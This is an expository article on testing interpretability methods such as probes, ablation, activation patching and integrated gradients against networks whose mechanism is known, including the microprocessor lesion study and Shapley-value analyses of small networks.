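# Testing interpretability methods on networks whose mechanism is known

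## The methods under test and what it means to know the answer

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoded sentence, and passes them through a series of stages. Each stage combines the numbers it receives using stored weights, and the last stage produces a prediction. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody chooses what the middle stages compute. Researchers try to find that out afterwards. Some of their methods look for a particular piece of information inside the network. Others switch off a part of the network or replace its values, and others use calculus to estimate how much each part contributed to an output.

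For most networks, researchers can't check whether a method's results are right, because they don't know how the network works. If a method highlights the background of a photograph, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be relying on the background. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between side effects of altering the data, faults in the network and faults in the method. The remedy is to run the methods on networks whose mechanism researchers already know and check whether the results match it.

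*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can list every weight and recompute every intermediate number. They lack a shorter description that a person can follow and that is still true of the arithmetic. A network's *mechanism* is the steps that turn its input into its output and the components that carry them out. *Ground truth* is whatever researchers know about a network independently of the method under test.

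### The parts of a transformer

Many of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

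$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything the components have contributed so far.

The attention step moves information between positions, using several *attention heads* in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the stream. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such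 as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The individual numbers between the two matrices are called neurons. At the end, the network converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token.

An *activation* is the number or vector that a unit or component produces on a given input. The *computation graph* has components as nodes and the flow of activations between them as edges, and a *circuit* is the subset of nodes and edges that carries out a given behaviour. The graph has a great many edges because all components add to one shared stream, which connects each component to every later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that the distinction between nodes and edges matters in experiments because altering a node changes what every later component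 receives, while altering an edge changes the input of only one component.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The methods are easiest to compare on a single example. Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. It has three hidden units, $h_1 = a$, $h_2 = a$ and $h_3 = b$, and its output is

$$y = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2).$$

Unit $h_3$ has no outgoing weight, so the output always equals $a$. The network holds two copies of $a$, either of which would be enough. It also holds $b$ but doesn't use it. Every method below applies to this network unchanged, even though it isn't a transformer. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used almost the same network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show how two popular families of methods miss inputs that clearly matter.

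### Probing

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. They record the activations at a chosen place in the network on many inputs and label each input with the true value of the variable, such as the part of speech of a word. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + c)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, training fits $W$ and $c$, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that were not used to train it.

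In the small network, a probe on the hidden layer reads $b$ with 100% accuracy by copying $h_3$, yet changing $b$ never changes the output. A probe shows that the activations correlate with a variable, but the later layers may ignore that variable. Barez and colleagues add that a probe can succeed by picking up something correlated with the target, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that a powerful enough probe can fit noise. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. This helps establish whether the variable is in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

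### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In an *ablation*, they overwrite a component's activation during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed normally, and record how much some measure of the output changes. The new value can be zero, the component's mean over a set of inputs, or its value on another input. Miller and colleagues note that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a network into states it never otherwise enters. Using the mean or a value from another input keeps the network closer to normal operation and removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

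When the small network runs on $a = 1$, setting $h_1$ to zero leaves the output unchanged at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and the same is true of $h_2$. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0, so anyone who ablated only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that no hidden unit matters.

Mean ablation of both units also leaves the output unchanged at $a = 1$. Over the four possible inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each average 0.5, so replacing both with their means gives $\min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1$. The output is now 1 for every input, so the network has lost all information about $a$, but only a test at $a = 0$ would reveal this. Zero ablation of the same two units makes the output 0 for every input, so the damage shows only at $a = 1$. Researchers often leave such choices implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which lists the replacement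 value, the output measure and the reference distribution among the factors that determine an ablation's outcome.

*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention or resample ablation, is the version that takes the replacement from a second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The experimenter repeats this for each component. Since both prompts are English statements about landmarks, the comparison isolates whatever handles the difference between the two landmarks and ignores the processing of English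 grammar.

The direction of patching can change which units it identifies. *Noising* copies activations from a corrupted input into a run on the clean input to see which ones break the behaviour. *Denoising* copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can give opposite results. When either of two units is enough to produce the output (an OR gate), noising them one at a time finds neither, while denoising them one at a time finds both. The results are reversed when the output needs both units (an AND gate).

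The small network is an OR gate. Copying $h_1 = 0$ into a run with $a = 1$ does not change the output, while copying $h_1 = 1$ into a run with $a = 0$ raises it from 0 to 1.

Redundancy of this kind also occurs in real language models. The standard example is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". When researchers ablate the attention heads that normally supply the name in the small language model GPT-2, backup heads that previously did little partly replace them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up about 70% of a lost contribution. Ablation then makes the original component appear less than a third as important as it was. This is a large error, though smaller than in the earlier small network, where the component appears to have no importance at all.

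Automated searches have the same problem. The ACDC algorithm, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works backwards, patching each edge in turn and deleting it if the output changes by less than a threshold. Suppose it patches in values from $a = 0$ during a run on $a = 1$. Patching the edge from $h_1$ doesn't change the output, so the algorithm deletes that edge. The edge from $h_2$ is then essential, so the algorithm keeps it. If it had tested $h_2$ first, it would have kept $h_1$ instead, so the order of testing determines which half of the mechanism it returns.

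### Attribution by gradients

Patching needs a separate run of the network for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a model with billions of weights. *Attribution* methods score each input, component or edge by its estimated contribution to the output, usually using gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in an activation, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for all components.

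At $a = 1$ the sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 2, well past the point where the output stops rising. A small change to either unit therefore leaves the output unchanged, and every gradient is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, a common refinement, still gives zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show the same problem with one variable. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, but its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise.

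They proposed *integrated gradients* as the cure. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the network's output as a function of its inputs. The same calculation works for hidden units. If $h_1 = h_2 = \alpha$ and $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, the gradient for each of these units is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half, where the output reaches its maximum, and 0 after that. Each therefore scores 0.5, and $h_3$ scores 0. The scores add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness, and the two interchangeable units get equal scores.

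That is a good result, but it depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, the mean activation, the sum is at the ceiling throughout, so both units score zero again.

*Attribution patching* approximates activation patching by multiplying the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on the two inputs. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the leading term of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. In the language models they tested, this term came mostly from nonlinear operations downstream of the patched component, and the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the component's own. They propose computing the term and adding it to the estimate.

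In the small network, attribution patching correctly predicts the effect of patching a single unit but not a pair. From a run at $a = 0$, it correctly predicts that patching either unit raises the output by 1. These predictions add up to 2, but patching both units raises the output by only 1. From a run at $a = 1$, it predicts no change for the pair, but the output actually falls by 1. The single-step correction would not fix this last estimate, because the second derivative is also zero where the function is flat. The accompanying error bounds assume a smooth function, and $\min$ is not smooth.

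The results for the small network, with zero as the baseline for integrated gradients and inputs differing in both $a$ and $b$ for patching:

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for $a$ | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a probe for $b$ | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Fall in output at $a=1$, unit set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output at $a=1$, unit set to its mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
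| Fall in output at $a=1$, unit patched from $a=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in output at $a=0$, unit patched from $a=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at $a=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients at $a=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each of these figures is the correct answer to a narrow question, but readers go wrong when they take it as the answer to a wider one.

### Presence, use and algorithm

A researcher might want to know whether a variable is present in the activations, which components use it to produce the output, or which algorithm those components run. Probes are used to test whether the variable is present, and ablation and patching are used to find the components that use it, with the reservations above. It is harder to determine which algorithm the components run.

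Three variants of the small network, differing only in their output rule, show how much harder this is. One computes $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ as before (OR), another computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ (AND), and the third computes the average, $(h_1 + h_2)/2$. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ both always equal $a$, all three networks give the same output on every input. Their hidden activations are also identical, so no probe on the hidden layer can tell them apart. Integrated gradients from zero assign 0.5 to each of the two working units in all three networks, and setting both units to zero at $a = 1$ always gives an output of 0. Setting only one unit to zero at $a = 1$ distinguishes the networks, because the output is then 1 in the OR network, 0 in the AND network and 0.5 in the averaging network.

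*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should borrow its standards from the study of causation. It uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. Neither finding establishes that they have located *the* refusal mechanism. Evidence from intervention is stronger than evidence from correlation, but it still leaves a class of candidate explanations, whose size depends on which interventions the researchers tried.

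### Scoring a proposed mechanism

To test a claim about an algorithm, researchers first write the algorithm down as a *high-level causal model*, a small set of named variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. They then align each variable with the units in the network that are hypothesized to represent it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) scores the match by patching, using pairs of inputs called the base and the source. The network runs on the base with the aligned units set to the values they take on the source, and the high-level model runs on the base with the same swap made to the aligned variable. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the two outputs agree.

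One candidate model of the small network has a single variable $V = a$ and outputs $V$. The four inputs give sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. When $V$ is aligned with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, the network agrees with the model on all sixteen, so IIA is 100%. When $V$ is aligned with $h_1$ alone, the two disagree on the four pairs where the base has $a = 1$ and the source has $a = 0$, because $h_2$ keeps the output high, and IIA is 75%. This is less impressive than it sounds, since even the useless $h_3$ scores 50%, from the pairs in which base and source share the same $a$. A perfect score also doesn't single out one description, because a finer model with two copies of $a$ feeding an OR gate, aligned with $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, reaches 100% too.

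Correct behaviour does not guarantee perfect IIA either. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs without error. Each hidden unit mainly carries one input but picks up a little of the other. On ordinary inputs, this leakage helps push the sum over its threshold. After a swap, the sum can fall short, which lowers IIA to 81.25%.

*Faithfulness* asks how well a proposed circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A common form, used in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, is a ratio:

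$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is the chosen measure of performance and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. As *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) spells out, 0 means the circuit recovers none of the performance and 1 means it behaves identically to the full network. Larger circuits tend to score better, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at several sizes and combines the results.

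At $a = 1$, with zero ablation, the circuits containing only $h_1$, only $h_2$, and both all have a faithfulness of 1. A perfect score therefore cannot show that a circuit includes every pathway that produces the output. That is an extra premise, which *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls circuit completeness. The paper says that the original study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 never stated whether its circuit met this premise. With mean ablation, the score is undefined because the network still outputs 1 when everything is ablated, which makes the denominator zero.

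Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Miller and colleagues counted six choices that go into a faithfulness experiment, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had made all the same choices, and when Miller and colleagues varied these choices, existing circuits scored very differently.

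IIA and faithfulness test a proposal against the network's own behaviour, so researchers can compute them without knowing the right answer. Computing *edge AUROC* requires knowing the true circuit. It is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen true edge a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The small network has three possible edges into the output, from $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and only the first two are in the true circuit. Integrated gradients from zero rank the edges perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. The plain gradient at $a = 1$ gives all three edges a score of zero, so its AUROC is 0.5.

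### Where the known answers come from

Researchers have obtained ground truth in several ways, and each fixes some facts and leaves others open.

Mechanisms are known most fully in systems that people built part by part, such as the three-unit network and the microprocessor on which researchers once tried out the methods of neuroscience. Every component and its purpose are on record. Whether trained networks are anything like these systems is still an open question.

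To make a *compiled* network, a person writes a short program and software translates it into the weights of a transformer. The algorithm is therefore known, as is where the network represents each variable. But these weights are far tidier than those that training produces, so a method may do well on compiled networks for reasons that would not carry over to trained ones.

A third approach trains the mechanism into the network. Geiger and colleagues turn the IIA test into a training objective. They swap activations between a base and a source input, then adjust the weights to make the network's output match the high-level model's output after the same swap. If the training error reaches zero, the high-level model provably describes the network under those swaps. In practice, the error stops a little above zero. The guarantee also does not cover how a component computes its variable internally,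 or whether unused copies of the variable exist elsewhere.

Researchers can also *plant* a single item in a network or its activations, such as a hidden behaviour or a set of artificial features pointing in chosen directions. They then know that the item is there and what it does, but they understand the rest of the network no better than before. When they plant a behaviour by training, they usually do not know which components carry it either.

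Sometimes the answer is *known only for the data*. Researchers generate the inputs by a process they control, so they know which part of each image determines its label or which hidden variable produced each sequence. This kind of ground truth is the easiest to obtain but also the weakest, because the network may have learned another way to get the labels right. In that case, a method that contradicts how the data were generated could be describing the network correctly.

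## Brain-analysis methods tried on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. They damage parts of a brain, record from single cells and train decoders on the recordings, much as interpretability researchers ablate units, inspect activations and train probes. Nobody knows how a brain works well enough to check whether the conclusions are right.

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, followed an old mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem that somebody has already solved. The essay imagines how biologists would try to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They buy a large supply of identical working radios and remove the parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music, and the long extendable rod at its end becomes the Most Important Component. A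 student in another laboratory finds a different object that some radios need instead of the rod. The two camps argue until somebody notices a switch that determines which one a radio needs. The finished catalogue of parts helps biologists repair a radio if a part has visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections show it.

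Lazebnik argues that a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one. This is his reply to the objection, which many biologists would raise, that cells are too complicated for an engineer's approach. Every test on a known system depends on his premise. The premise is reasonable but may have exceptions. For example, a method that averages over many similar units might work only on large systems.

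The essay was satire, and nobody ran the experiment on a radio. Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of it on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They list *On the Precarious Path of Reverse Neuro-Engineering* (Marom et al., 2009) among earlier papers that raised the idea as a thought experiment.

### The chip and its three behaviours

The chip was the MOS 6502. This chip and a nearly identical model ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. A team of enthusiasts had removed the casing from several 6502s, photographed the silicon and worked out how the 3,510 transistors connect. From this they built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.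 They treated each game as the equivalent of one animal behaviour.

Engineers know how such a chip works at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form circuits such as adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic logic unit. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts needed to carry it out. For example, these parts may add the contents of two registers, which each store one byte. A transistor in an adder does the same job whichever game is running.

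The study tested whether standard analyses would lead a researcher to this description. Conditions were far better than in any brain because the chip is deterministic, it has only one kind of transistor, and the recordings were complete. Missing data therefore could not explain a failure.

### Wiring and single lesions

Jonas and Kording applied an algorithm they had written earlier, which sorts nerve cells into types by their connections and locations, to the part of the chip that holds three of its registers. One of the resulting groups contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared data line. The chip physically has only one type of transistor, though a neuroscientist would have concluded from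 these groups that there were several. The groups reflect a mixture of local and chip-wide wiring. This was arguably the most successful of the analyses, since the groups do correspond to functions that transistors perform, but it doesn't show how those functions combine into a computation.

The experimenters next tried lesions, the counterpart of ablation. They forced every transistor permanently "on", one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

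| Effect of breaking one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip contains. By the usual logic of lesion studies, the 186 transistors in the second row would count as specific to a game, some of them to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that one game happens to need during start-up and the others don't. A fourth game would probably have produced a different list.

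The test was also coarse, since a fault that ruined the game after the first frame would have counted as no effect. Forcing a transistor on is only one way to break it, just as zero is only one possible replacement value in an ablation. Forcing the same transistors off might have moved some of them to another row.

### Recordings of the chip's activity

For the remaining analyses, the experimenters treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse of a nerve cell.

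Jonas and Kording began with tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate depends on a feature of the outside world. For each transistor, they counted spikes over the preceding 100 time steps and plotted the count against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. None of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting brightness, though a neuroscientist would have said that they represent it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning comes from the stages of the game, because each stage involves particular colours and particular computations. A probe on an artificial network can also succeed because of a shared cause like this.

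The second analysis measured correlations among 64 transistors recorded during the opening of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, which suggests that the units act independently, but the number that fired at the same moment varied in a way that independent units could not produce. Researchers have found the same combination in nerve tissue and take it as evidence of strongly coordinated states across the whole population. The chip does have this kind of coordination, but it reveals little about how the transistors interact, because very simple interactions were enough to produce the same statistics as living cells.

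Electrodes placed between nerve cells record the local field potential, the summed activity of the surrounding tissue. The experimenters imitated it by adding up the switching in each region of the chip and smoothing the result. Each region had its own rhythms, and the signal's strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Neuroscientists have interpreted regional rhythms as clues to how brain areas communicate, and such power laws as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the border between order and disorder. On the chip, the rhythms were by-products of the computation, and there is no good reason to attribute criticality to a processor.

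*Granger causality* is a way of inferring influence from recordings alone. To test whether region $X$ influences region $Y$, researchers fit two models that predict the present activity of $Y$. One uses only the past of $Y$, and the other adds the past of $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k Y_{t-k} + e_t, \qquad Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k X_{t-k} + e'_t .$$

If the second model predicts better, $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. Jonas and Kording used the conditional form, with $p = 20$, in which both models also include the other recorded regions. They applied it to the field potentials of five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers, and the accumulator, a register that holds results of arithmetic.

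This method correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits and the registers influencing the accumulator. It also showed the decoder influencing the registers, which fits the design, since decoded instructions switch registers on and off. But during Donkey Kong it showed communication between the decoder's two parts, which work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher without the design could not have told the correct links from the false ones. The method's weakness is that it defines influence by prediction. If a third region drives $X$ and then, a little later, $Y$, the past of $X$ will help to predict $Y$ even though $X$ does not affect it. Conditioning on the third region removes this problem, but only if that region was recorded.

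The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates a large table of activity $X$ by a product $WH$ of two smaller tables with no negative entries, so each transistor's activity is approximated by a weighted sum of a few shared time courses. The experimenters chose six time courses because that number gave the most interpretable results, then correlated them with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. Two time courses matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. A neuroscientist would have correctly concluded that the population of transistors encodes these variables, but knowing this would hardly help anyone understand how the chip adds two numbers. The comparison also depended on a list of 25 labelled signals, which nobody has for a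 brain.

### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that a chip is not a brain, and Jonas and Kording accept much of this. Brains are noisy and slow and do far more in parallel, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and undamaged areas can take over from damaged ones. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that losing a few neurons usually changes behaviour slightly, whereas a program on a damaged chip tends either to run or to crash. He cites an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed a small brain area in zebrafish larvae that researchers considered important for swimming. The fish began to swim more often.

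It isn't clear that the differences between the chip and a brain excuse the methods' poor results on the chip. Many of these differences make the chip easier to analyze, and brains, like the chip, have modules, rhythms and units whose role changes with context. Artificial neural networks fall between the two. Researchers can record everything in them and repeat any run exactly, as with the chip, but the networks often tolerate damage, as brains do.

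The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. A game uses nearly every part of the processor, so finding that a lesion stops the game reveals little about what the broken part does. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. Activation patching with matched prompts, such as the Louvre and Colosseum pair, is meant to isolate a computation in a similar way. Jonas and Kording did not run the single-operation test in their 2017 study, so the study provides no evidence of how much better lesions would have worked.

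Benster also thinks the study left out the most promising kind of experiment, driving small groups of units directly. A researcher who set the voltages on one transistor and watched the result would soon learn what a transistor does. Doing the same with small groups of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and then the adders. This would probably work on the chip, but it requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins. Nobody knows that for the brain, or even whether the brain divides into such modules.

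Working out how a circuit works is much easier with a good guess about what it computes. Jonas and Kording say they could have looked for adders if they had known processors contain them. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up their challenge in a fruit fly circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way the fly's head is pointing. Its author simplified the wiring to its effective structure, then searched for connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a circuit in which a patch of activity moves around a ring like a compass needle. The search succeeded, but it began with a specific hypothesis about what the circuit computes.

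Wiring diagrams have also become more useful since 2017. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes a simulation of a whole fly brain in which researchers silence or activate chosen neurons, and experiments on living flies have confirmed its predictions. But a simulator can predict the effect of a lesion without explaining it. The chip simulator predicted the effect of all 3,510 lesions, yet no one could have explained the Donkey Kong transistors from those results alone.

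### Breaking several parts at once

Each chip lesion disabled only one element, and single lesions fail to detect either working unit in the three-unit network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) looked for effects that single lesions miss, using a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that had learned to play Space Invaders. They produced it with an evolutionary algorithm that altered the wiring as well as the weights, so that no designer's ideas would shape its structure. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human player.

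Silencing one neuron at a time suggested that two of the input neurons mattered most. Fakhar and Hilgetag then cut the connections one at a time. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage and severely impaired the network. Yet silencing neuron 0 had made almost no difference, even though it removed that connection along with the neuron's 10 others.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it so that the network can choose other actions. If a lesion removes only the self-connection, neuron 0 dominates the other outputs and the player stands still until an alien shoots it. Removing the exciting input as well keeps neuron 0 inactive, and the network plays normally again. Neuroscientists call such recovery after a second injury a paradoxical lesion effect, and first described it in cats.

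To capture such interactions, the study used the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the members of a team. The value of element $i$ is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ runs over all orderings of the $n$ elements, $S_i(R)$ is the set of elements that come before $i$ in the ordering, and $v$ is the score when only the listed elements are intact. In words, it is the average improvement from adding $i$ to a partly damaged network.

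A simplified version of the circuit around neuron 0 shows the difference. Keep only the self-connection $L$ and the exciting input $E$, and let the score be 1 if the network plays and 0 if it freezes. It freezes only when $E$ is intact and $L$ is not:

| Intact connections | Score |
|---|---|
| $L$ and $E$ | 1 |
| $L$ only | 1 |
| $E$ only | 0 |
| neither | 1 |

Cutting $L$ alone lowers the score by 1, and cutting $E$ alone doesn't change it. Each Shapley value is an average over the two orders in which $L$ and $E$ can be added. Adding $L$ first changes the score by 0 and adding it after $E$ changes it by 1, so $L$ gets 0.5. Adding $E$ first changes the score by −1 and adding it after $L$ changes it by 0, so $E$ gets −0.5. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network, where the exciting input had appeared to have little importance in single-lesion tests. The same calculation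 would give 0.5 to each of the two redundant units in the three-unit network.

51 connections have far too many combinations to test them all, so the study sampled 1,000 orderings, for a total of around 70,000 different lesions of neurons and connections. Large models would need much rougher estimates.

The researchers also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons. The lesions that disturbed them most also tended to lower the score most, so the two measures appeared to confirm each other, but neither agreed with the Shapley values. The agreement between the two measures was weak evidence for either because both came from single lesions, which can miss effects that depend on several neurons together.

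This makes the case against single lesions sound a little stronger than it is. Cutting connections one by one did identify the self-connection as the most important, and the puzzle about neuron 0 was a sign of something interesting. The Shapley value also gives an odd result. Because it averages over many damaged networks that never occur in normal play, it assigns the exciting input a large negative score, even though removing that input from the healthy network changes nothing. It also gave only a ranking, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to follow the activity of a few neurons by eye to find the mechanism. Nobody had designed the network, so their interpretation is the only ground truth, though it accounts well for the whole pattern of lesion results.

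In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit, Kording and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values to test whether a unit's recorded activity shows how much it contributes. They trained a 36-unit network to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers and computed each unit's contribution at every time step. One unit appeared almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed considerably to the output because later stages of the network amplified its activity.

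### Why decoder weights mislead

Neuroscientists also train linear decoders, which predict a variable from a weighted sum of many recording channels, and they often draw the weights as a map of where the brain holds the information. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that such a map can be wrong even when the decoder is perfect. Take two channels,

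$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Channel $x_2$ contains no signal at all. A linear decoder computes

$$\hat s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,d .$$

To recover $s$ exactly, the decoder needs $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -1$. The best decoder is therefore $x_1 - x_2$. It gives $x_2$, which carries no signal, a weight as large in magnitude as that of $x_1$, because subtracting $x_2$ removes the disturbance.

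The empty channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues set the averages of two classes 3 units apart on $x_1$ and equal on $x_2$, with correlated noise on both channels. The optimal weight on $x_2$, the empty channel, was twice the weight on $x_1$. It was also positive this time, so the sign of a weight can't be used to identify an empty channel either.

Their correction reverses the direction of the model. The decoder expresses the signal in terms of the channels, and the corrected version expresses each channel in terms of the decoded signal, $x = a\hat s + \varepsilon$, where the remainder $\varepsilon$ has no correlation with $\hat s$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ gives

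$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the first example $\hat s = s$, so $a_1 = \mathrm{Cov}(s+d, s)/\mathrm{Var}(s) = 1$ and $a_2 = \mathrm{Cov}(d, s)/\mathrm{Var}(s) = 0$. The empty channel drops out, as it should. With several decoded signals at once, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$. The original weights have the same shape as the corrected pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated with one another, which is rarely true of brain recordings.

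Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, each containing a signal with a known spatial pattern and a much stronger disturbance. The corrected patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, while the raw weights correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76. The plain covariance of each channel with the target, which needs no decoder, did as well as the correction. The correction also relies on a good decoder. If some of the disturbance remains in the decoder's output $\hat s$, channels that contain only the disturbance will appear in the corrected pattern.

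A linear probe on a neural network is a decoder of this kind. Its weight vector is the best direction for reading out a variable, which may differ from the direction the activations move when the variable changes.

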